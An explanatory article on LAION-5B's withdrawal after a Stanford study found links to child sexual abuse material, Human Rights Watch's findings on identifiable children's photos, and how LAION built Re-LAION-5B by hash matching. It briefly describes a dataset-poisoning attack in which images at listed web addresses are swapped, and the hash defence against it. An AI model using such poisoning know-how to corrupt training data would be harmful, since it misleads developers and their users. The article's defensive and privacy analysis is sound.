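# LAION's response to Hye Jung Han's findings and the Re-LAION-5B dataset

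## What LAION-5B was and why it was withdrawn in 2023

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for training AI models. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, came out in March 2022 and listed about 5.85 billion images on the public web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION took the dataset offline after a Stanford study found in December 2023 that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In 2024 Hye Jung Han, a children's rights and technology researcher at the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, found that the dataset also linked to identifiable photos of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) published her findings on Brazilian children in June and on Australian children in July. LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B,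 in August 2024.

### How LAION built the list and how developers used it

LAION began with the German researcher and teacher Christoph Schuhmann. According to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*, he wanted a large public dataset partly so that a handful of powerful companies would not control the future of AI. OpenAI had trained its image-text model CLIP on 400 million captioned images but kept the dataset private. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, set out to give outside researchers a dataset of comparable or larger size. Volunteers did the work. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, sponsored it.

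The raw material came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived the web since 2008. It publishes a snapshot about once a month, and a recent one covers about 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched the archived page data for images with "alt text", the short description that screen readers read aloud for blind users, and found more than 50 billion candidates. About 300 small machines then downloaded the images in parallel so that CLIP could check each one against its text.

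CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers (vectors). LAION measured how well each image matched its text by the cosine similarity of their vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the candidates. This step tested only whether the text matched the image. According to the datasheet in the paper's *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, LAION did not notify the people in the images, who may never have agreed to the upload.

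LAION published the dataset as a very large table. Each row holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few automatic scores, such as an estimate of how likely the image is to be unsuitable for a workplace. The table contains no images, and according to the datasheet LAION did not keep the ones it had downloaded, so developers had to download them again to train a model. LAION supplied a free tool that fetched each image from its host, resized it and stored it with its caption. Ten machines could download the whole set in a week.

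Schuhmann and colleagues advised that only academic researchers should use the dataset, and the datasheet warned against putting any model into production on the uncurated data. However, the licence that Beaumont (2022) announced for the table in *LAION-5B* imposed "no particular restriction", so the warning was not binding.

### Four places where one photo can exist

One of the pictures Han found in Brazil shows a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the file's embedded information revealed both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. If a parent had posted the photo on a family blog, it would exist in four places once LAION had listed it and a developer had trained a model on it, and deleting it from one might not affect the others.

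1. The website that hosts it. The parent or the site's operator can delete the file. LAION's link then leads nowhere, and anyone who works through the list afterwards gets no picture.
2. LAION's list of links. LAION can delete the row, but the photo stays on the blog, where other crawlers can still find it.
3. The copies that developers downloaded. These sit on the developers' own disks, and a deletion on the blog or in LAION's list does not touch them.
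4. The trained model. It keeps no folder of pictures. The photo has nudged the numbers that determine what the model draws, and deleting the file elsewhere leaves those numbers as they are. How much of a single photo can survive in this form is one of the points on which Han and LAION disagree.

In its datasheet, LAION told people who found sensitive pictures of themselves to ask the host to delete them, after which the content would vanish from LAION-5B "automatically". Deleting a picture from its host does make it unavailable through the dataset, but its address and caption stay in LAION-5B. In some of the cases Han found, the caption or address contained the child's name.

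### The Stanford study

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel tried to measure how much child sexual abuse material LAION-5B linked to. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the misuse of online technology, and had earlier worked on security at Facebook. People around LAION had worried about this material for some time, but based on anecdotes. Thiel started in about September 2023, after an outsider brought him a sample of suspicious entries. None matched known abuse material, but he continued because the sample had raised the question of how to check such a dataset properly.

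American law forbids most researchers to view or possess these images, so the Stanford team had to identify them without looking at them. Child protection organisations keep hashes, which are short codes computed from files, of images they have already identified. Thiel's team relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that uses perceptual hashes, which still match after small edits such as resizing. The service fetched and compared each image without Stanford downloading anything. The team also compared exact hashes, which change if any bit of the file changes, with a collection from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

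Matching of this kind can only find images that somebody has already reported. To find others, the team searched for images similar to confirmed ones and used software that estimates whether an unknown image shows abuse. The team then sent candidates to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view them, and the staff confirmed what they could and discarded false matches. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the addresses as they went, so removal from the host websites was already under way when the study appeared.

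The study identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The suspected entries make up about one in 1.8 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion rows, but this fraction is a poor measure of how common the material was, because Thiel never checked most of the rows. He checked hundreds of thousands of images, chosen because they seemed most likely to be illegal. Thiel recalled in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press, that the matching service accepted about five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking the whole dataset would take about 37 years.

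These figures are minimums, and the true totals are unknown. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as everything else, the original number would have been about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what he could see, which fits his own estimate of 30 to 50% more. But he expected abuse images to disappear faster, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. He did not say which count he was multiplying. The suspected entries would give roughly 6,500 to 16,000, and the validated ones 2,000 to 5,000. There are reasons for the guess, since hash collections are incomplete and the software that picked out candidates makes mistakes, but no calculation supports it. LAION later rejected the higher extrapolations after matching the list against other hash collections.

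An image that had left its host by late 2023 could no longer be reached through LAION's list, but a developer who had downloaded it in 2022 might still have it, and a model might have learned from it. The study's harshest conclusion was therefore that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset's images, even as late as 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal pictures.

Thiel was more cautious about how the abuse images affected models. A model trained on adult pornography and innocent photos of children can combine the two to generate abuse images without having been trained on any, and researchers had until then assumed that this fully explained what such models could produce. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence of their own, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but he did not claim that it was large. If he is right, removing every illegal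 link would still leave ordinary family pictures, the kind Han later looked for, contributing to the problem.

### The withdrawal and LAION's filters

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from 2021, offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. In its notice, LAION (2023) said the withdrawal was temporary and made "in an abundance of caution". It said its datasets contained only links, and it invited the Stanford researchers to help improve its filters. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that finds and removes abuse images, to identify suspect content.

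After talking to the Hamburg data protection commissioner, LAION also stated in the notice that CSAM data "must be deleted immediately" under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Article 17, the right to erasure, obliges holders of personal data to delete it on certain grounds. LAION could remove data only from its own files, and LAION (2024) later recounted that it had urged all users to delete the dataset or clean their copies.

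LAION defended its earlier work by saying that it had applied "rigorous filters" before release, and referred readers to its announcement of LAION-400M. In that announcement, *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, Schuhmann (2021) described an automatic procedure that used CLIP to estimate whether an image was sexual, then checked the caption and the picture for signs of minors. He considered the procedure very conservative because it discarded many harmless entries, but those discards don't show how much the filter missed. The same announcement reports a hand check of 3,456 entries in which the tagger for sexual content caught four and missed eight. Those numbers are very small, and LAION trained a better tagger for LAION-5B. Still, the filters relied on a model's estimate of what a picture showed and did not compare images against lists of known abuse images.

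Thiel thought LAION could have avoided this mistake. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset. This would not have caught images missing from the lists of known material, but the criticism is hard to answer, because many large platforms already checked uploads against such lists and LAION's machines were downloading the images anyway. Thiel's impression, reported in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023), was that AI enthusiasts had built the dataset without much knowledge of the available safety measures. Common Crawl accepted no blame, and its director, Rich Skrenta, told O'Brien and Hadero that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan what it took. Thiel acknowledged that he could do the study only because LAION had published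 its data. He suspected that other companies' generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside those companies could check.

### The dispute over advance notice

LAION wrote in August 2024 that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the organisation responsible first and gives it time to act. LAION argued that Stanford had skipped this step and so left harmful links in circulation for longer than necessary.

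At the time, KTVZ cited a statement on LAION's website that it had received a copy of the report from Stanford, and Gizmodo reported that LAION took the dataset down on the Tuesday after getting an embargoed copy. Both reports are consistent with LAION's account if Stanford's copy arrived only at the last moment, and neither suggests that LAION had weeks to prepare. LAION's complaint about notice, at least, seems fair. Earlier warning would have let it stop new downloads sooner, though it could not have recalled the copies already made.

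Stanford's source had already tried the usual reporting route, however. Thiel told Hendrix that the outside party who came to him had been "not able to get any action taken". 404 Media identified the person behind the tip as Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, who also described an earlier case. In August 2022 somebody reported a disturbing entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face. Seven months later, in March 2023, an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. It is unclear how much of that delay was due to LAION and how much to Hugging Face. LAION already knew of the general risk. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had written in the group's public chat in 2021 that they had tried to eliminate such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". This history doesn't excuse Stanford from giving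 notice, but it makes it easier to see why someone with a warning would take it to a research group instead of filing another report.

LAION hoped to finish its review and put the dataset back online in the second half of January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. The review was still running at the end of May, when Han contacted LAION about photos that were legal.

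## LAION's reply to Han and the removal of the links she reported

At least 85 girls in Brazil had reported that classmates used AI to turn their social media photos into sexually explicit deepfakes. Han told Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials*, that she wanted to know how the tools could produce such realistic images of Brazilian children, which led her to the training data in LAION-5B.

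An early search of 600 images found 41 personal photos of children, according to Just Security's *Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*. One showed a baby in a onesie embroidered with a bee. Its web address contained her name, and the file's metadata gave the location of her grandparents' house in rural Tennessee. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states, and in July it reported 190 photos from every Australian state and territory. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* describes a photo of two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Some photos had no name attached, but many included enough information about the time and place to identify the child.

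LAION accepted that the links were in its dataset and promised on 1 June to remove them. It disagreed with many of the conclusions Han drew from them and denied that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim.

### Deleting a link while the photo stays online

LAION's spokesman, Nate Tyler, told Roytburg in June that removing links from the dataset would not remove anything from the web. In July, LAION added in a statement to the Australian technology publication Information Age that as long as the photos stayed public, other parties could collect them for their own datasets, which would "remain closed in most cases" (*Photos of Australian kids used to train AI without consent*). LAION's own datasets were open to inspection, so people could at least discover that a picture was in circulation and ask the host to take it down.

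This is correct, and it is a good argument that removing the links was not enough, but removing them was still useful. Han pointed out to Roytburg that the links themselves contained identifying information about children. When a row held a child's name and preschool, LAION was publishing those details itself, and deleting the row stopped that. Deleting it also removed a way to find the photo. Many of the photos did not turn up in online searches, but LAION's table listed their addresses next to descriptions of what they showed.

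The original web pages, including their captions, also stayed in Common Crawl's archive. Its director, Rich Skrenta, made his statements on deletion in response to complaints from publishers rather than parents, but the archive works the same way for family blogs and newspapers.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) wrote that Common Crawl's crawler visits only publicly accessible pages, never logs in, and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what not to visit. He also said that Common Crawl complies with removal requests made in good faith, but it cannot edit an archive file after publication without breaking the file's integrity. Instead, it leaves the address out of later crawls and hides it in its public search tools. Anyone can still download the old file unchanged, as Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their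 Content* noted in 2026.

Publishers with lawyers have struggled to get more than this. In July 2024, the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents media companies and other rights holders, asked Common Crawl to remove its members' material. Common Crawl's lawyer replied in December that about half of it was gone. Yet according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, system logs show no change to the archive's content files since 2016, and Skrenta did not explain where such percentages came from.

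Common Crawl has kept to its 2023 view that responsibility lies with whoever uses its data. In a submission to a British government consultation on copyright and AI, it argued that organisations training models, rather than archives, should apply any opt-outs. To help them do so, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives from publishers. Skrenta (2026), in *Common Crawl Foundation*, reported work on a technical standard that would let websites state how others may use their content. In a 2026 letter, Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' content and remove what it already has.

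None of this helps parents much, because they don't control the robots.txt file of a school's website or of YouTube, and they probably don't know the archive exists. If the photo is still online, a developer who repeats LAION's procedure on the same archive files will find the same link again, unless the developer excludes it. The surest remedy is therefore to delete the photo from its host, as LAION recommended.

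### Who should take the photos down

Human Rights Watch and LAION worded this recommendation differently. In its June release on Brazil, Human Rights Watch wrote that LAION had said children and their guardians "were responsible for removing" personal photos from the internet, and that LAION considered this the most effective protection. heise's *Human Rights Watch* repeated the paraphrase for German readers. On 3 July, Human Rights Watch replaced the equivalent passage in its Australian release with a direct quotation and attached a correction notice saying so. In the quotation, LAION urges Human Rights Watch to "reach out to the individuals or their guardians" and encourage them to remove the content, but does not assign responsibility to anyone. The Brazilian release still contains the paraphrase.

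The correction was fair to LAION, but LAION itself then said something similar to the paraphrase. It told Information Age that parents should "behave responsibly and not post private sensitive data" about their children on the public internet. It also called for awareness campaigns against "irresponsible posting".

Han rejected this. In SBS News' *Personal photos of Australian children secretly used to train AI*, she said it was "not fair" to expect children and parents to protect themselves against a technology that is "fundamentally impossible to protect against". She thought that families had every right to post happy moments online and that governments had a duty to protect the pictures by law.

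LAION's advice is sensible for a parent deciding today whether to put a child's full name and preschool in a caption. But it is unfair as a judgement on the families Han found, because some of them had uploaded their photos a decade before LAION-5B existed, when nobody could have expected this use. Some of the Australian photos also came from schools, hired photographers or the children themselves rather than from parents. The Australian consumer group CHOICE points out in *Photos of Australian kids found in huge AI training data set* that a parent who never posts anything can't stop a daycare centre or a sports club from doing so.

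Later events in Australia partly support LAION's position. Between January and March 2026, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety commissioner, received more than 100 reports of anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with images taken from official school websites and social media pages. Much of the content involved AI, including face swaps and sexualised deepfakes. In July the commissioner urged schools to review how they share pictures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). This advice resembles LAION's, but the commissioner addressed it to the institutions that run the pages.

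To make a face swap, the abuser needs a picture of the victim and a tool that already works. The picture need not have been in a training set, so deleting it from LAION's list would not have helped these pupils, though taking it off the school's website might have. Human Rights Watch, however, asked Australia to include an explicit ban on scraping children's photos for AI training in its planned Children's Online Privacy Code. Such a ban would do little to stop someone from copying a photo by hand from a school's page. Human Rights Watch also asked for a ban on digitally manipulating children's likenesses, which fits these cases much better.

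### Whether the photos were public

LAION denied that its dataset drew on private sources. It told Information Age that everything Human Rights Watch had obtained was publicly available, and that Human Rights Watch "would like to pretend it is not the case".

Han's best counterexample is a close-up of two boys pulling faces, taken from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had set the video to "unlisted", so it did not appear in YouTube's search results, though anyone with the address could watch it. YouTube's terms forbid most scraping of information that might identify a person, including faces, and Human Rights Watch thought this case appeared to violate them. YouTube did not respond to the group's request for comment. Han could not find some of the other pictures on the public versions of the websites they came from. She told SBS News that some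 schools had shared event photos with families on parts of their sites that were "not really publicly accessible".

LAION and Han used "public" in different senses. LAION's machines downloaded each image from its address without a password, so any other computer with the address could have done the same at the time. In that sense, LAION is probably right that all of the photos were public. This could include the school pictures, because a school may leave a page without a password but not link to it from the main menu, or may leave old files on its server after a redesign. Han meant that hardly anyone could have come across the pictures and that the people who posted them had relied on this. Judging by the unlisted video, she is also right.

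Her sense matters more for the question of consent. Evie Kendal, a bioethicist at Swinburne University in Melbourne, told Dudley-Nicholson in *Photos of Aussie kids scraped, used by popular AI tool* that it made no difference whether the photos were public or restricted. Parents who let a school put pictures on its website had not agreed to have them used in an AI dataset. LAION's reply about public availability does not address this objection.

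### What the sample can show

LAION also criticized Han's method. It told Information Age that nobody could draw serious conclusions from "very small, handpicked samples", which were "certainly not representative".

Human Rights Watch said that it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries. That comes to fewer than 5,850 images, a ceiling that Information Age reported as the actual size of the sample. Suppose Han had drawn 5,850 entries at random and found 190 photos of Australian children:

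190 / 5,850 ≈ 3.2%

3.2% of 5.85 billion ≈ 190 million photos

Australia has about 27 million people, so this would mean roughly seven photos of children for every resident, in a dataset that covers the whole world and consists largely of other things. A smaller sample would make the estimate even higher. Scaling up the Brazilian figure in the same way gives 170 million. The early search, which was not limited to one country, found 41 in 600, or 6.8%, which would give about 400 million children's photos worldwide. Brazil and Australia, which together have about 3% of the world's population, would then account for 360 million of them.

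These numbers can't all come from random samples of the full dataset. In its releases and submissions, Human Rights Watch gives the share of the data it reviewed but does not explain how it chose the entries. The results look like those of a targeted search. The 190 Australian photos covered every state and territory, and their captions identified children from six Indigenous peoples, including the Tiwi and the Warlpiri. Searching captions for place names and the names of peoples would produce a collection like this, though that is a guess about the method.

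LAION was probably right that the sample was not representative, and nobody should use it to estimate how many children are in LAION-5B. But LAION was wrong that no serious conclusion follows from it. Han's main finding was that the dataset contained links to identifiable photos of children, some with their names and whereabouts. One confirmed example is enough to establish that, and LAION itself had confirmed the links.

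Human Rights Watch said its count was "likely to be a significant undercount." This is very probably true, because a manual search of such a large list will miss a lot. But the reason it gave, that it had reviewed only a tiny share of the list, is weaker than it sounds. If Han looked where she expected to find children, the unreviewed entries would contain far fewer photos of identifiable children per thousand than the ones she saw. A random sample of several thousand entries, with a published rule for what counts as an identifiable child, would have given a usable estimate. LAION had the data to do this but did not offer its own figure.

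### Three months from promise to confirmation

LAION promised on 1 June to remove the links and said it would tell Human Rights Watch once it had done so. By early July it was telling journalists that the work was finished, and both Information Age and Dudley-Nicholson reported that it had removed the images Han identified. But Human Rights Watch (2024) stated in a submission to an Australian Senate committee that it had received no confirmation as of 9 July. It was still waiting on 16 August, according to its update to the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child.

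Both accounts can be true, because there was no public dataset to check until LAION released the revised version on 30 August. Information Age was mistaken when it wrote in July that the dataset had gone back online after a brief absence. Only three weeks earlier, Tyler had told Roytburg that LAION hoped to republish it soon. The removal LAION described in July must therefore have been from its own working files, which Han could not inspect.

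The delay probably did little harm, since nobody could download the links from LAION in the meantime. But LAION had promised a message that would have taken minutes to write, and eleven weeks later it had told the press but still not sent the message. LAION is, as Tyler put it, a "nonprofit, volunteer organization", which only partly excuses this.

After Re-LAION-5B came out, Human Rights Watch confirmed in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (3 September 2024) that the photos it had reported to LAION were no longer in the dataset. This is the best evidence that LAION kept its promise, because Human Rights Watch had the most reason to look for failures.

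The published counts are harder to match up:

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Photos in the early search | 41 |
| Human Rights Watch, June and July 2024 | Photos | 170 from Brazil and 190 from Australia, 360 in all |
| LAION, August 2024 | Links received from Han | 41 in a first report and 358 in a second, 399 in all |
| Human Rights Watch, September 2024 | Children shown in the photos | 358 from Brazil and 362 from Australia, 720 in all |

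Counts of links, photos and children are not directly comparable, because one photo can show a whole class and the same photo can sit at two addresses. The 360 photos from Brazil and Australia show 720 children, an average of two per photo, which is unremarkable for family and school photos. LAION's first batch had 41 links, the same as the number of photos found in the early search, and its second had 358, two fewer than the 360 photos, so the 399 links may well cover the same material apart from a couple of duplicates or omissions. But LAION logged all of them under 30 May, the date it recorded for Han's first contact, and did not say which countries the second batch covered. The 358 links in LAION's count also match the 358 Brazilian children in Human Rights Watch's, which could be a coincidence or a mix-up. Neither organisation has published a reconciliation of the figures.

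LAION and Human Rights Watch also described the contents of the links differently. LAION wrote that on inspection only some of the 399 links led to private information, and that it could not confirm any sensitive data in "many others", but it gave no number for either group. Human Rights Watch reported that LAION had confirmed that some of the photos came with sensitive information. The two statements are compatible, but they reflect different ideas of what needs protecting. LAION was looking for details such as names and addresses, while Human Rights Watch objected to the use of a child's recognisable face without consent, whatever the caption said. LAION did not concede that point, but it removed every link that matched Han's list, including those in which it had found nothing sensitive.

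## How Re-LAION-5B was made and what it removed

Han's links reached LAION late in a revision that was mainly about CSAM. According to the log in LAION's August announcement, it began collecting data from Thiel and child protection organisations in February 2024 and had finished nearly all the matching by the end of April. Han's links led to legal pictures, so LAION could open them. It could not open links to suspected abuse images, so it needed a way to delete those entries without viewing the images.

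### Matching hashes without opening any link

LAION already had hashes of the images in its list, computed in March 2023 for an unrelated reason. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had warned in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could replace the image at a listed address, so that later downloaders would train on an image LAION had never checked. They proposed publishing an exact hash of each original image so that downloaders could discard any file whose hash didn't match.

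In 2024 LAION used the same hashes to look for abuse images, in three steps:

1. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and C3P sent LAION hashes of images they had identified, and IWF also sent hashes of web addresses. A hash can't be turned back into a picture, so LAION received nothing illegal.
2. LAION compared these hashes with the ones it had stored for its own entries.
3. Where two hashes agreed, LAION deleted the entry. Nobody visited the address.

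Because no image had to travel over the internet, LAION could check its whole list, where Thiel had managed only a selection. Thiel contributed hashes too, and LAION reported these results:

| Source of the hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION gave the total as 2,236, but the three figures add up to 2,861. Presumably some entries matched more than one list and LAION counted them once, which would account for the difference of 625.

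If so, C3P and IWF together found at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries. The other 1,089 or more, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list, which was about 5,000 times shorter. Some of those may be images that no organisation had confirmed as abuse, but a dataset builder who used only the two large collections would still have missed about half of what LAION removed.

LAION says that Re-LAION-5B is free of links to material its partners knew of "as of July 2024", but its published log supports a cut-off in March. The last list it records from C3P arrived on 20 March and the last from IWF on 26 March. LAION may have received later updates without logging them.

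### The two versions and an unexplained gap

After deleting the matches and Han's links, LAION removed a much larger group of entries that its automatic filters had marked as suspicious, and published the result as Re-LAION-5B-research. According to the announcement, this filtering removed 1.121% of the original dataset, or about 65 million entries. A stricter version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, also leaves out most sexually explicit images. LAION says it removed 3.044% of the original dataset, or 176 million entries, to make this version. Both versions contain only links that were already in LAION-5B.

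The stricter version better addresses Thiel's concern that a model can combine adult pornography with innocent photos of children. The "research" version still links to many images of both kinds. Neither version excludes photos just because they show children, so an ordinary family picture that Han didn't find would normally still be listed.

To download either version from Hugging Face, users must share their contact details and accept conditions. LAION also asks for their affiliation and their consent to use the data for research. LAION's page describes the files as "publicly accessible" to anyone who accepts, so these steps seem to serve more to record who downloads the data than to restrict access.

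The announcement names Apache 2.0 as the licence, but the Hugging Face page for the English "research" file showed CC-BY-4.0 in late 2024, when the user JassAlhammadi proposed changes to its description in *Update README.md*. Both licences permit commercial use, though LAION advised "strongly AGAINST" using the data in industry, and even more strongly against building end products on it in its original form. LAION had given similar advice about LAION-5B, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that developers still made substantial use of that dataset to train commercial models.

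Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 entries, according to the announcement, about 323 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. The filtering step behind the "research" version accounts for 65 million of the missing entries, and the hash matches and Han's links account for fewer than 3,000. LAION does not explain the remaining 258 million or so.

The original counts, which Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, give by language, can be set beside those on LAION's Hugging Face pages (in billions of entries):

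| Captions | LAION-5B | "research" | "research-safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| Other languages | 2.26 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| No identified language | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Total | 5.85 | 5.52 | 5.35 |

The announcement's total of 5.5 billion therefore describes the "research" version. The stricter version has about 170 million fewer entries, close to LAION's figure of 176 million. So the 3.044% is probably in addition to the 1.121%, although the announcement can be read as giving it as the total removed from LAION-5B. This still doesn't explain the 258 million.

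LAION could have explained the extra deletions in the dataset card, the description that accompanies a dataset on Hugging Face, but in 2026 the page for the English "research-safe" file still had no card. LAION may have dropped entries for which it had no image hash, perhaps because the picture had already disappeared by early 2023. That would fit its statement that Re-LAION-5B contains only entries it has checked against the lists, but LAION has not confirmed it. The extra deletions don't make anyone less safe, but because of them, an entry's absence from Re-LAION-5B is little evidence that something was wrong with it.

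### Deleting links without publishing a list of them

That uncertainty helps with a problem Thiel described to Hendrix in December 2023. He had initially hoped that finding and removing the illegal links would be enough. But developers keep such datasets in systems that record every change. If LAION had deleted a few thousand links and published the new version, the record of changes would have been a list of addresses of abuse images. Thiel wasn't sure whether publishing such a list was legal. He concluded that the datasets needed to be "substantially reformulated", for example by removing explicit material or all images of children.

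LAION responded by deleting tens of millions of other entries at the same time. Anyone can still compare the old and new lists to get the diff, the entries that appear only in the old list. But the 2,236 matches are scattered among about 323 million entries, or one in roughly 145,000, and nothing in the diff shows why LAION removed any particular entry. LAION therefore considers the diff safe to use. This makes the matches harder to find but doesn't make the links secret, since they remain in every old copy of the list.

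The diff also lets people who hold old copies of the dataset clean them. Suppose a laboratory downloaded pictures A, B, C and D in 2022, and Re-LAION-5B lists only A and C. B might be an abuse image and D a shoe advertisement, but the laboratory can delete both, along with their captions and addresses, without opening them to find out. This also deletes the photos Han reported, because their links are missing from the new list too. It is the only part of LAION's response that can affect pictures that developers have already downloaded.

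However, it works only if the holder runs it, and LAION could not compel anyone to do so. In *Questions, answered*, LAION says that it cannot act on data outside its control, such as old releases that circulate via torrents, which let users pass files directly to one another. The Stanford Internet Observatory had made the same point in 2023, when it said that open datasets are hard to clean because no central authority hosts the actual data.

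Hosting platforms can block copies of the old dataset, and Hugging Face blocked at least one that a user had uploaded. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, says the original has "legal issues" and directs visitors to the "research-safe" files. The block stops new downloads from that page, but people who already downloaded the copy still have it.

### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

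LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" for links to potential abuse images known to its partners. That is roughly right for known links, because some of the matched links were dead and others may have led to images that were not illegal. LAION also said the number "clearly refutes" claims that extrapolated Thiel's findings to many thousands. That does not follow, because the dataset may also have contained links to abuse images that its partners did not know about.

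The total of 2,236 is too low by an unknown amount. It leaves out abuse images that nobody had reported and, because LAION compared only exact hashes, known images that a website had resized or saved again. Exact hashes were better suited to the purpose Carlini and colleagues had in mind, for which they rejected perceptual hashes because an attacker could alter a picture just enough to fool them.

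Thiel's study, which did not rely on exact hashes alone, had already found 3,226 suspected entries, 990 more than LAION's total, the supposed limit. Many of the unvalidated entries could be false alarms, but nobody has shown that they are.

Exact matching may have missed many images. In LAION's log, at least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes on Thiel's list matched nothing in LAION-5B. LAION doesn't say how Thiel compiled the list, but its length is close to his count of suspected entries. If the hashes came from those entries, they all belonged to images that LAION-5B linked to, and matching failed for at least 45% of them. Files could have changed between March 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and Thiel's work that autumn. But Thiel may have included hashes from elsewhere, in which case the failures don't show that exact matching missed anything.

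Even if the matching missed that many, LAION may have removed the entries anyway. It designed its broader deletion to cover the kind of entry in which the matches had turned up, so the deletion probably also caught many altered copies and unreported images. Re-LAION-5B is therefore likely cleaner than hash matching alone would have made it, and LAION likely removed more than 2,236 abuse images.

The matching is evidence against very large estimates. If LAION-5B had linked to tens of thousands of unaltered copies of known abuse images, comparing the whole list with 16 million hashes should have found them. But the matching doesn't rule out Thiel's guess of two to five times what he had found. LAION's total is 2.2 times his 1,008 validated entries, which is within that range if he meant to multiply the validated entries.

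LAION also argued that the 1,228 matches beyond those 1,008 were very likely dead links, because Thiel had worked with the same C3P information and had validated only 1,008 links as live. But Thiel had checked only a small selection of the dataset, so any working link outside that selection would also be among the 1,228. Thiel's own list produced 1,714 matches, so it accounted for at least 706 of the 1,228, more than half, and the lack of validation does not show that those links were dead.

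LAION also reasoned that organisations which know of an image usually get it taken down. That is sometimes true, but elsewhere in the announcement LAION calls it a "worrying signal" that about 1,000 well-known links were still live more than a year after it assembled the dataset. Thiel's explanation was that many platforms check a picture only when a user uploads it, so one uploaded before the platform introduced checks, or before anyone added its hash to a list, can stay online for years. He suggested that platforms scan what they already host.

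Many of the 1,228 links may well have been dead by August 2024, since Stanford had been reporting addresses for months. But dead links matter only for people who download the images now. The full count of matches still applies to a developer who downloaded them in 2022.

### LAION's advice to other developers and later use of the dataset

LAION had defended its "rigorous filters" in 2023, but it concluded from the revision that even the best current filters could not by themselves guarantee protection from abuse images in datasets of this size. It recommended that anyone assembling data from the web work with organisations such as IWF and C3P and filter against their hash lists, which is essentially what Thiel had said LAION should have done from the start. LAION also proposed a shared scheme to give researchers access to such lists, mixed with large numbers of irrelevant hashes so that nobody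 could use them to search for the images.

According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements and said the next step was to withdraw models trained on the old data. His opinion carries weight because he had been LAION's main critic, but he was not an independent examiner of the result because he had supplied the hashes behind most of the matches. Human Rights Watch checked only that its own links were gone. Repeating the hash comparison would require access to lists that IWF and C3P share with partners.

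Researchers who have used Re-LAION-5B have mostly relied on LAION's cleaning without checking it. In 2025, for example, Merchant and colleagues selected 19 million large images from the English "research-safe" file to train image generators. They described LAION's revision but did not test it. They also replaced every caption with an AI-written description because web captions are erratic. As a side effect, the new captions do not carry over children's names from the original web pages, though the children's faces remain in the images.

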